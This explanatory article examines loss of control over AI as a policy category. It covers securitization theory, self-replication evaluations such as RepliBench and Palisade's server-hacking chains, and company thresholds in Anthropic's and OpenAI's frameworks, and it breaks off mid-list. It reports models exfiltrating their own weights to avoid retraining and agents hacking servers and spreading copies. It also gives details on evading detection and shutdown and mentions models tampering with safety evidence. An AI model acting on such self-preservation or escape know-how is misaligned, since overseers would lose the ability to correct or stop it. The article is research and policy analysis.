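# Loss of control as an AI risk category between misuse and extinction

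## Misuse, extinction and the category between them

In AI policy, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The worry is mostly about agents, which are AI models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, running code, sending messages and sometimes spending money. Since 2023, loss of control has appeared in AI companies' safety policies, in laws, and in governments' emergency planning and joint declarations. Official definitions differ considerably in what they count as loss of control.

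Loss of control is a fairly new category to government. People who wanted officials to take severe AI dangers seriously used to describe AI mostly as either a tool that would help malicious people do harm or something that might cause human extinction. An agent that escapes its operators' control, with no criminal involved and nobody killed, fits neither description well.

### A culprit, or the whole species

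The misuse framing covers cases where a person uses AI to cause harm. For example, a terrorist might ask a model how to make a pathogen more contagious, or a gang might use one to write the code for an attack on a hospital network. These cases have a culprit, and governments have dealt with this kind of harm for decades and already have officials responsible for it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) reports that in the United States, growing awareness of AI as a security problem drew in the Department of Homeland Security, including its office for countering weapons of mass destruction and its cybersecurity agency.

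The remedies look familiar too. A government can require developers to limit what their models do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA that could be used for peaceful or hostile ends. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and their test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this requirement with standard practice in pharmaceuticals and aviation. Officials can take these steps without having an opinion on whether machines might one day act against people.

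The best-known expression of the extinction framing is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, added Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and noted the absence of Meta's executives.

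The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The LessWrong announcement expressed the same hope in terms of the Overton window, the range of ideas the public regards as acceptable.

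The one-sentence statement does not explain how AI would cause extinction. Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told journalists of numerous routes to disaster, including people using AI to create bioweapons. The misuse and extinction framings therefore overlap, since a person could in principle use AI to kill everybody. The extinction framing differs in its stakes and, in its purest form, involves no human culprit. It also lacks a precedent. Pandemics have a long record and nuclear war has Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

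Extinction is also narrower than existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition Hobson and Corry (2023) quote in *Existential security*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature end of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second part might well include a future in which humans survive under machines they can no longer correct. In official texts, a government can therefore write about the survival of humanity as a free agent without using the word "extinction", or use "catastrophic" to mean a very bad cyberattack.

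### What a model can do and what it tends to do

AI researchers break down the question of whether a system could slip out of control, and four of their terms recur in company and government documents.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, users or society intend. It can arise without an obvious blunder because developers do not specify a model's aims directly. They train the model by rewarding outputs that score well, and it may pick up a habit that scores well in training but goes wrong elsewhere. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to edit the tests. The definition also covers several parties whose wishes can conflict. A model that helps a user poison someone is misaligned with society even though it does what the user intends.

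Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Testers measure it by setting the task outright, supplying tools and allowing repeated attempts. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, since better instructions might have brought it out or the model might have underperformed on purpose. Propensity is what a model tends to do without being asked. To measure it, testers give the model an ordinary job, leave an opening such as an unguarded password, and count how often the model uses it. That count depends heavily on the scenario, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

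An official who knows what a model can do knows most of what is needed to judge the danger of misuse, because a human supplies the intent. Loss of control may involve no such human, so the model's abilities are a weaker guide to the danger. A model that could copy itself to a rented server may never do so, and a badly misaligned model that cannot get past a login page can do little harm. Serious danger requires a capable model, a tendency or accident that leads it to use its abilities harmfully, and operators who have given it enough access.

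A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that, once a model reaches it, requires the developer to take specified precautions. For example, if a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer must guard the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) against theft before releasing anything. The precautions apply even if no attack has occurred. The same kind of rule works for loss of control, where the threshold could be a model's ability to copy itself to another computer. But such a threshold covers only what the model could do, which is about half of the problem for loss of control.

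### How a danger becomes a question of survival

International relations scholars Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) used the term "securitization" for the process by which societies come to treat something as a mortal danger. In *Security*, they argued that security is a particular type of politics, which people can apply to all sorts of issues, from armies to the environment. They belonged to the Copenhagen School, named after the peace research institute where Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver took part in the 1990s debates over what "security" meant (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025).

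In rough outline, securitization begins when a speaker with some standing declares that a danger threatens the existence of something the audience values, known in the theory as the referent object. The speaker then claims the right to go beyond normal rules to save it. Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, quotes the 1998 book's version of the appeal, "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". This appeal alone is only a securitizing move. Securitization also requires an audience that accepts the claim, followed by emergency action that breaks free of the rules. The theory cannot be used to determine whether the danger is real. Wæver mostly regarded securitization as a failure of ordinary politics and preferred issues to return to public debate, though Taureck insists that this preference has no bearing on the theory's use as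 an analytical tool.

The 2023 statement partly fits the pattern, since it has eminent speakers, a referent object (humanity) and a threat to that object's existence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells go further and class it as full threat-based securitization on a global scale, partly because the comparison with nuclear war places AI among dangers that have justified exceptional measures. That seems too strong, because the signatories asked for a "global priority" but named no measures. By the 1998 criteria they made a securitizing move, and governments' later actions would show whether any of them accepted it.

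Most securitization concerns states. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, recalled that their school had expected this because states and similar groups can easily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who appeals on behalf of the whole world struggles to find an audience. They added the idea of macrosecuritization for cases where the thing to protect is larger than a state. A macrosecuritization can group many smaller fears under one large one, as the Cold War did with dozens of local conflicts.

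Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of existential risk, asked why attempts to protect humanity as a whole from shared threats keep failing. His dissertation abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, argues that the outcome depends on the great powers because no world authority can act for humankind. Their leaders face two competing narratives, one in which humanity is in danger and the powers have a common interest in saving it, and another in which the nation is in danger from its rivals. When leaders accept the national narrative, they fear their rivals more than the shared threat, and each power looks after its own strength. Sears thought the result depended on how stable the distribution of power was, how much influence domestic advocates had over the state, and what political leaders believed about the threat.

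Sears tested this on three cases: the attempt at international control of atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward. Three cases are few, and the biological one is awkward because it ended in a treaty. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read that episode as a success that began with national self-interest. States first gave up their biological weapons programmes on national security grounds, the United States partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and then negotiated the ban. Sears died in March 2023, about ten weeks before the extinction statement, so his AI case covers neither the statement nor the policies that followed it.

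Other scholars explain the failures differently. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) found the existing explanations ad hoc and focused instead on time, since calling a threat existential means telling people that humanity's future may be finite. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the atomic bomb that builds on Sears, puts more weight on early doubts. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had formed around the weapon, and getting rid of it had become very difficult.

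The same author adds that a danger can be small in any one year but large over a long period, which may also apply to AI. A constant 1 per cent annual chance of disaster, for example, comes to about 63 per cent over a century. Each government may find the gamble acceptable because it gets most of the benefits during its term and leaves most of the risk to its successors.

The national story has strong advocates in AI. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that cast the United States as the free world's champion in a race with China. The forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* used Sears's scheme to argue that such writing helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. Also in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence.

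### Risk as routine

Governments can also take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. Writing about climate policy in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) argued that risk politics has its own logic. Corry distinguished threats, which cause harm directly (such as an enemy with missiles) and call for defence, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible and call for long-term precaution. Corry called treating an issue as a risk "riskification". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a version of this distinction from later work, in which describing an issue as a threat justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, while describing it as a risk justifies safety margins.

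A capability threshold is a nearly pure case of riskification. It does not require an enemy, it applies before any harm occurs, and the developer checks each new model against it indefinitely.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both logics in twenty-five American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, tagging passages with thirty codes. In Biden's executive order, "regulation" made up about 20 per cent of the tags and "militarization" under 2 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, "militarization" made up about 11 per cent and "regulation" about 3 per cent. The technical organisations wrote more often about humanity as a whole, sometimes in the language of risk. For instance, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned in Beijing in 2024 of "catastrophic or even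 existential risks to humanity" but proposed routine remedies, namely research and international governance.

In their counts, the code "control" appeared together with "catastrophic" 41 times and with "adversary" 13 times, while "security" appeared with them 29 and 25 times. The texts therefore linked control more often with disaster than with enemies, and the difference was much smaller for security. This is at best a hint about loss of control, because so broad a code may also include export controls and arms control, and twenty-five texts from one country cannot represent AI policy in general.

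Hobson and Corry warned that riskification, by bringing risks into security politics, could spread security measures much further than anyone originally wanted, because the conditions for possible harm are everywhere. Their example was Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument, which in their reading leads to pervasive surveillance of the planet. They also distrusted "humanity" as a thing to secure, because somebody has to decide who speaks for it, and a powerful few could pass off their own interests as everyone's. For anyone worried about extinction, the opposite danger may be more pressing, that officials will treat a question of survival as routine compliance and stop addressing survival itself.

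### Why loss of control could join the two

Loss of control is a useful category both for people focused on misuse and for people focused on extinction. Officials used to misuse policy can address it with the same methods, and nobody involved has to believe that AI could cause extinction. Testers who check whether a model can help with a cyberattack can also check whether it can get around a shutdown command, and a company can tie precautions to either result.

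Someone who does believe in extinction risk can see the same test as the first step of a longer path. In a minor mishap, an agent might ignore an instruction to stop and delete a customer's files. A more capable agent might copy itself to outside servers so that its operators cannot switch it off. Later, thousands of copies might acquire money and computing power faster than anyone can trace them. In the worst case, people cannot recover control at all, and whether they survive depends on what the systems happen to pursue. At every stage, the mechanism is the same: a system acts against its operators' wishes and resists correction. No single mechanism connects misuse to extinction in this way, since each step up requires a person who wants more damage.

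Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list loss of control with cyberattacks and biological weapons among the global threats that also endanger each state individually. A government acting only to keep its own monopoly on force might therefore protect everyone else too. The pursuit of national security would then help humanity survive, whereas Sears saw it as a hindrance. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take their precedent from biological weapons and have no case in which loss of control itself had this effect. Competition between states could equally prevail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control over AI as a "less familiar" third risk of an arms race, which implies that the states most afraid of losing to a rival may be the ones most likely to lose control.

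The link between small mishaps and extinction is also still partly speculative. An agent deleting a file against instructions is evidence that agents can disregard instructions. It is weak evidence about whether a future system could defeat every attempt to stop it, because people usually notice small failures and fix them. Sceptics can accept that minor incidents happen and still reject the claims about extinction. This makes the category easy to adopt, and a government can adopt it without being concerned about human extinction.

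*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, starting from the puzzle that their rhetoric about AI dangers converges while their practice diverges. Two authorities may both write "loss of control" but mean different events and obligations by it. Answering four questions about each official text or company policy reveals these differences.

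1. What event counts? An agent that disobeys once might qualify, or only a system that nobody can ever bring back under control.
2. What measurement reveals it? A test of capability, a test of propensity and a report of a real incident catch different things, and some texts name no measurement.
3. What duty follows? A developer might have to write a report, add safeguards or stop work on the model, and a government might have to do nothing.
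4. Does the text mention humanity's survival? If it does, it matters whether the mention sits in the part that creates duties or only in the preamble.

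## Testing whether a model can copy and sustain itself

Autonomous replication means a model copying itself to other computers and obtaining the resources to keep running without human help. It was one of the first forms of loss of control anyone tried to measure, and AI companies soon added it to their safety frameworks. Once copies are running on unidentified machines, people have to find and disable every copy.

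People had worried about runaway AI for decades, but the idea was too vague to test. In 2023 ARC Evals, an American research group now called METR, proposed a more specific idea, "autonomous replication and adaptation". METR (2024) describes it as the abilities an AI agent needs to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new challenges.

### Four jobs

A model would have to do four things to survive away from its developer. First, it would have to obtain money and computing power by earning, buying or stealing them. Second, it would have to get a copy of its own weights, which is trivial if anyone can download them but hard if the developer guards them. Third, it would have to install that copy on a new machine and get it running on the available hardware. Fourth, the copy would have to keep running despite crashes, unpaid bills and attempts to remove it.

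Evaluators usually test these jobs separately, partly for safety. A fully successful test on the open internet would release a model that can copy and sustain itself, and a realistic one might involve using real bank accounts or breaking into strangers' computers. Separate tests also show more about weak models. If a model must do all four jobs in order and fails the first, it scores zero and the testers learn nothing about the other three.

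For its 2023 tests, ARC Evals built four agents by connecting GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to tools for acting on a computer, and gave them twelve tasks. An easy task was to find a password among a computer's files, and a harder one was to install an open language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on others. ARC Evals warned that these results could not rule out that the next generation of models would be able to copy and sustain themselves. The tests measured capability rather than propensity, since the testers told the agents what to do.

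### The Fudan red line

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed a "self-replicating red line". OpenAI and Google had rated their flagship models as lowest-risk for self-replication. The Fudan researchers tested two less capable models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, and asked each to copy itself. Llama produced a live, separate copy in 50 per cent of trials and Qwen in 90 per cent.

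The forum essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* answered "yes and no" to whether these results were concerning. It objected to gaps in the statistics and noted that the models had made their copies on a separate filesystem, which falls well short of METR's threshold. The statistical complaint is fair. With ten trials per model, five successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 24 to 76 per cent, and nine successes with about 60 to 98 per cent. That is too few trials to be confident that Qwen was the better of the two models.

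The set-up matters more than the sample size, because the researchers provided the computer, the weights were already to hand, and nobody was trying to remove the copy. The models mostly had to do the third job, installation, which human administrators do routinely. A follow-up by the Fudan group in March 2025 reported success for 11 of 32 systems, some running models with as few as 14 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file), which is small by current standards. This showed that installation does not require a leading company's best model. If the red line is making a working copy on request, on a machine within reach, models had crossed it by 2024. But most people who fear runaway AI have in mind a model that can keep itself going against opposition, which the experiments did not test.

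### RepliBench

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released a broader set of tests called RepliBench. It has 20 families of tasks in four domains, which roughly match the four jobs. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and another involves the identity checks that financial services run on new customers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families.

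That score is a "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is a generous measure. A model that succeeds at a task in 7 per cent of attempts has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. This measure makes sense when the model can try again, but less so for something like an identity check, where a failed attempt may alert somebody.

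The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The report's summary gives the rise as "5% to 60%" without mentioning that it covers only 11 evaluations. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the computers they had obtained and to keep their access.

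The UK AI Security Institute called the tasks simplified versions of the real actions and thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at the time. In a companion post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it added that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

Later benchmarks include *SOCK* (2025), which combines five tasks into a single score for self-replication. The score makes models easy to rank but doesn't show which tasks they still fail.

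RepliBench and the Fudan results seem to conflict. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) called the evidence on autonomous replication speculative, rating the Fudan follow-up as weak evidence that models have the ability and RepliBench as weak evidence that they lack it. The most likely explanation is that the tests differed in difficulty. The Fudan models copied themselves to a place they could already reach, while RepliBench tested many more obstacles, but only separately. Neither showed a model replicating for long without human help against a realistic series of obstacles.

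### From the parts to the whole

Suppose that replication takes five steps and a model succeeds at each one 80 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the model will complete all five about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Separate scores for each step can therefore make a model seem closer to replicating itself than it is.

Scoring each step separately can also understate the danger. If the model detects each failure and gets a second try with the same odds, its chance of completing each step rises to 96 per cent and its chance of completing the whole chain rises to about 82 per cent.

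Both calculations assume independence, meaning that success at one step does not change the odds at the next. Without that assumption, the separate scores put only loose limits on the success rate for the whole chain. For example, a model might attempt a five-step chain 100 times and succeed at each step in 80 of those runs. The whole-chain rate is 80 per cent if the same 20 runs fail at every step, perhaps because the model misread its instructions at the start, but zero if a different 20 fail at each step, because every run then fails somewhere.

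Success at one step is probably not independent of success at the others. The steps require some of the same skills, so a model that is good at fixing software errors will do better at several of them. Early choices also affect later steps. For example, if a model rents the cheapest server, its copy may not fit on it. When steps are tested separately, the evaluator usually supplies a clean starting point, but in a real chain the model has to continue from its own earlier work, including any mistakes.

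Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research directly measured how often models could complete a whole chain of steps. They told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a working copy of a language model there and check that it answered queries. Claude Opus 4.5 completed each of the first five steps in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse the task. It then copied the weights in 32 runs and started the software in 26, but produced a working copy in only 6. The success rate averaged 86 per cent across the eight steps but was 16 per cent for the whole chain.

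In their data, the steps were clearly not independent. In one set, 90 runs reached the login step but 107 gained full control of the target server, because a flaw in the server let the model skip the login. A tester who had treated login as a necessary step would have underestimated the model. Among the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), late failures typically happened because the model ran out of room for its working notes or file transfers timed out. A short test of installation alone might not reveal that a model would run out of room.

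### Whole chains in 2026

Success rates in Palisade's tests rose quickly from one model generation to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, completed the chain in 6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81 per cent. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate across all runs was about 15 per cent.

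The Claude and GPT models installed one of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than copies of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, so its result is more relevant to self-replication in the strict sense. It succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave this model a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human intervention.

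A chain of copies, like a chain of steps, is less likely to succeed the longer it gets, because the probabilities multiply. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs on the first jump, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. With only one attempt at each, the chance of making all three jumps would be about one in a thousand. A copy that can keep trying would do much better, as long as nobody notices the failures.

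The target servers were easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, stored login details where real servers rarely do, and had the expensive graphics chips the model needed. The researchers also told the model which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the internet would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

Two later experiments address that bottleneck. *Import AI 467* (Clark, August 2026) describes a prototype virus by researchers from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere that uses the graphics chips of the computers it infects to work out how to infect more. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether a replicator needs such chips at all. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes that cost about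 $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 100-word paragraph would take roughly six minutes.

The two researchers had set up the boxes themselves, so they tested spreading separately. They had GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, try to spread a smaller model through a closed network of eight simulated devices. The smaller model reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that passing notes from one generation of copies to the next raised the success rate for installation from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. Later copies can learn from the mistakes of earlier ones, which is another reason to distrust the simple multiplication.

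The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out the main objection, that the model in charge ran elsewhere and so did not replicate itself. This seems right, and it applies equally to Palisade's Claude and GPT runs. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that the researchers had removed some security steps, which they were open about. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and reports that they regard their results as an upper bound.

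Still, Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps and made mistakes mainly when combining them. They expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its historical rate. Palisade's figures rose so fast that it would be unwise to assume the last few steps will stay difficult.

### From copying to losing control

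All these results concern capability, and there is much less evidence about propensity. The UK AI Security Institute defines self-replication as models making copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted", but its tests do prompt them to. It had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025.

There is some evidence that models tend to copy themselves under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials. The researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5 per cent in a control condition. Air and colleagues also mention tests in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure while managing a cluster of computers.

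That last result is harder to interpret than it looks because agents in such tests have to keep a service available, and starting more copies is an ordinary way to do that. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) introduced a harsher scenario, in which an automated process keeps shutting services down to reclaim resources. The paper treats copying as especially worrying when an agent ignores resource limits or an instruction not to proliferate, which is much better evidence of a dangerous tendency than copying alone.

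A criminal could also release a self-copying agent on purpose, as people have long done with computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine. Releasing the agent would be misuse, and if the criminal could no longer recall the copies, the result would also be loss of control. The Morris worm of 1988 spread much faster than the student who released it had intended. The model would only have to follow instructions, not try to escape on its own, and Air and colleagues point out that people can train an open-weight model not to refuse.

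Copies also have to survive attempts to remove them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes persistence as practical when new copies appear faster than defenders take old ones down. Suppose that each copy makes another every three days and survives for ten days, on average. The number of copies then doubles about every three days, although a population starting from a single copy still has a 30 per cent chance of dying out. If defenders cut the average survival to two days, the population eventually disappears, even if the model is equally capable.

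Security experts disagree about whether a model could copy itself before defenders stopped it. Watkins, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, doubts that the most powerful models could replicate at present, because they need so many resources. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. In their tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intrusion.

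Some agents may not need to move the large files. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, observes that small text files of around 50 kilobytes define an agent in OpenClaw, a popular agent framework. Such an agent could spread by copying only those files and connecting to a model that someone else runs. This would be easy to hide, but the model's provider could cut the agent off.

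Zhou and Freeman think a replicator on household devices, by contrast, would be hard to shut down because it has no central point, though it might take days to double. It would also have little computing power. The Chinese article reports their estimate for a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of two million television boxes and routers, about the peak size of one called Kimwolf. It could run about 133,000 copies, but with the combined computing power of only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Even if people failed to remove such a replicator for years, as they have with ordinary worms, that would not mean they had lost control of anything that threatened their survival.

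Loss of control can also happen without replication across the internet. In May 2026 METR published a study of how four AI companies use unreleased models internally. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, summarised it as concluding that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside those companies. A model in that position already has its weights and a powerful computer, so it can skip most of the tasks that replication tests measure.

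## Company thresholds for autonomy and automated AI research

AI companies first addressed loss of control in their safety frameworks mainly through a rule on autonomy and replication. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each downgraded or dropped replication as a concern in their frameworks. They gave more weight to automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The companies disagree about how much automation is dangerous, how to measure it and how they would have to respond.

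### Why research stands in for misalignment

Automated AI research is a concern partly because it could leave developers less time to find and fix faults. They usually have months between one generation of models and the next, but if AI did most of the research, those months could shrink to weeks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a point at which new abilities and risks, including risks to human control of the system itself, appear too quickly for the company's oversight practices.

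The other reason is that a model doing this work can influence its successors. It may write their code, prepare their training data and analyse the results of their safety tests. A misaligned model in that position could pass on its own aims or falsify the test results without leaving the company's computers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models with "the opportunity to manipulate how their successor systems are trained and deployed".

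Research ability is only a rough proxy for misalignment. A perfectly obedient model would cross the threshold if it could replace every researcher, and a model that is mediocre at research could plant a hidden flaw without crossing it if it had access to the training code. Companies favor the proxy partly because they can observe research output, whereas a model's aims are much harder to establish.

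### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own precautions. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. One trigger for ASL-3 was early signs of autonomous replication, defined as success on half of a list of tasks, such as breaking into a simple web server.

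In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare safeguards faster, but stricter safeguards would no longer follow automatically. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not justify ASL-3. The checkpoint used software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

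The same version added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how the company has dealt with them.

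Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. From October 2024, it had to argue from the best available evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned, sensibly, that fixed tests go out of date and can miss new dangers. But an argument leaves more room for judgement than a fixed test, and makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a company has broken its own rule.

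After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed the relevant threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It describes a collective action problem in which, if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

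The version in force since July 2026, 3.4, has two thresholds that bear on loss of control. The one for automated research covers several fields in principle, including energy and weapons, but Anthropic tests only for AI research at present. A model crosses it in either of two ways:

- It could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
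- AI progress has at least doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding condition. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At twice the speed, two years of such progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress, because doubling the inputs to research need not double its results.

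Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold if AI contributes a great deal but overall progress does not speed up. Suppose that without AI tools the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold, and that AI keeps it at ninefold. AI then accounts for half of all progress in multiplicative terms. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That makes sense if the worry is speed, but it is less reassuring about influence, because a model responsible for half of all progress already has many opportunities to shape its successors.

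The policy's other threshold, for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers some of that gap. It applies to models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Because the threshold depends on use as well as capability, a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

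This threshold requires Anthropic to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends a stronger standard, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not carry out such sabotage. While the danger is barely plausible, the developer can argue that its models lack the necessary capabilities. Later, the argument would probably need monitoring, restrictions on access, and evidence that the models have no propensity to deceive or sabotage.

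If a model crosses the threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development activity, looking for suspicious behaviour by both people and models. It also plans ambitious security projects, alignment assessments and at least one outside review. It recommends that companies across the industry make an argument that not even their chief executives could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also warns that AI might by then be producing much of the evidence about its own safety, and says analysts should consider whether AI systems have tampered with that evidence.

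Anthropic's policy mentions humanity's survival only briefly. A footnote lists "existential threats" and a fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk. The sabotage threshold refers to "global catastrophe", which could include extinction but does not require it.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, released as a beta in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), had a category called model autonomy, which combined several abilities that OpenAI has since separated. A model reached the top level, Critical, if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal human instruction, copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, or do AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that remained above Medium risk after safeguards, and to stop developing one that remained Critical.

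The second version, from April 2025, split this category up. Self-improvement became one of three Tracked Categories, with biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI tests models for these before deployment and ties duties to two levels. A model is High in self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

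- It is a superhuman research-scientist agent.
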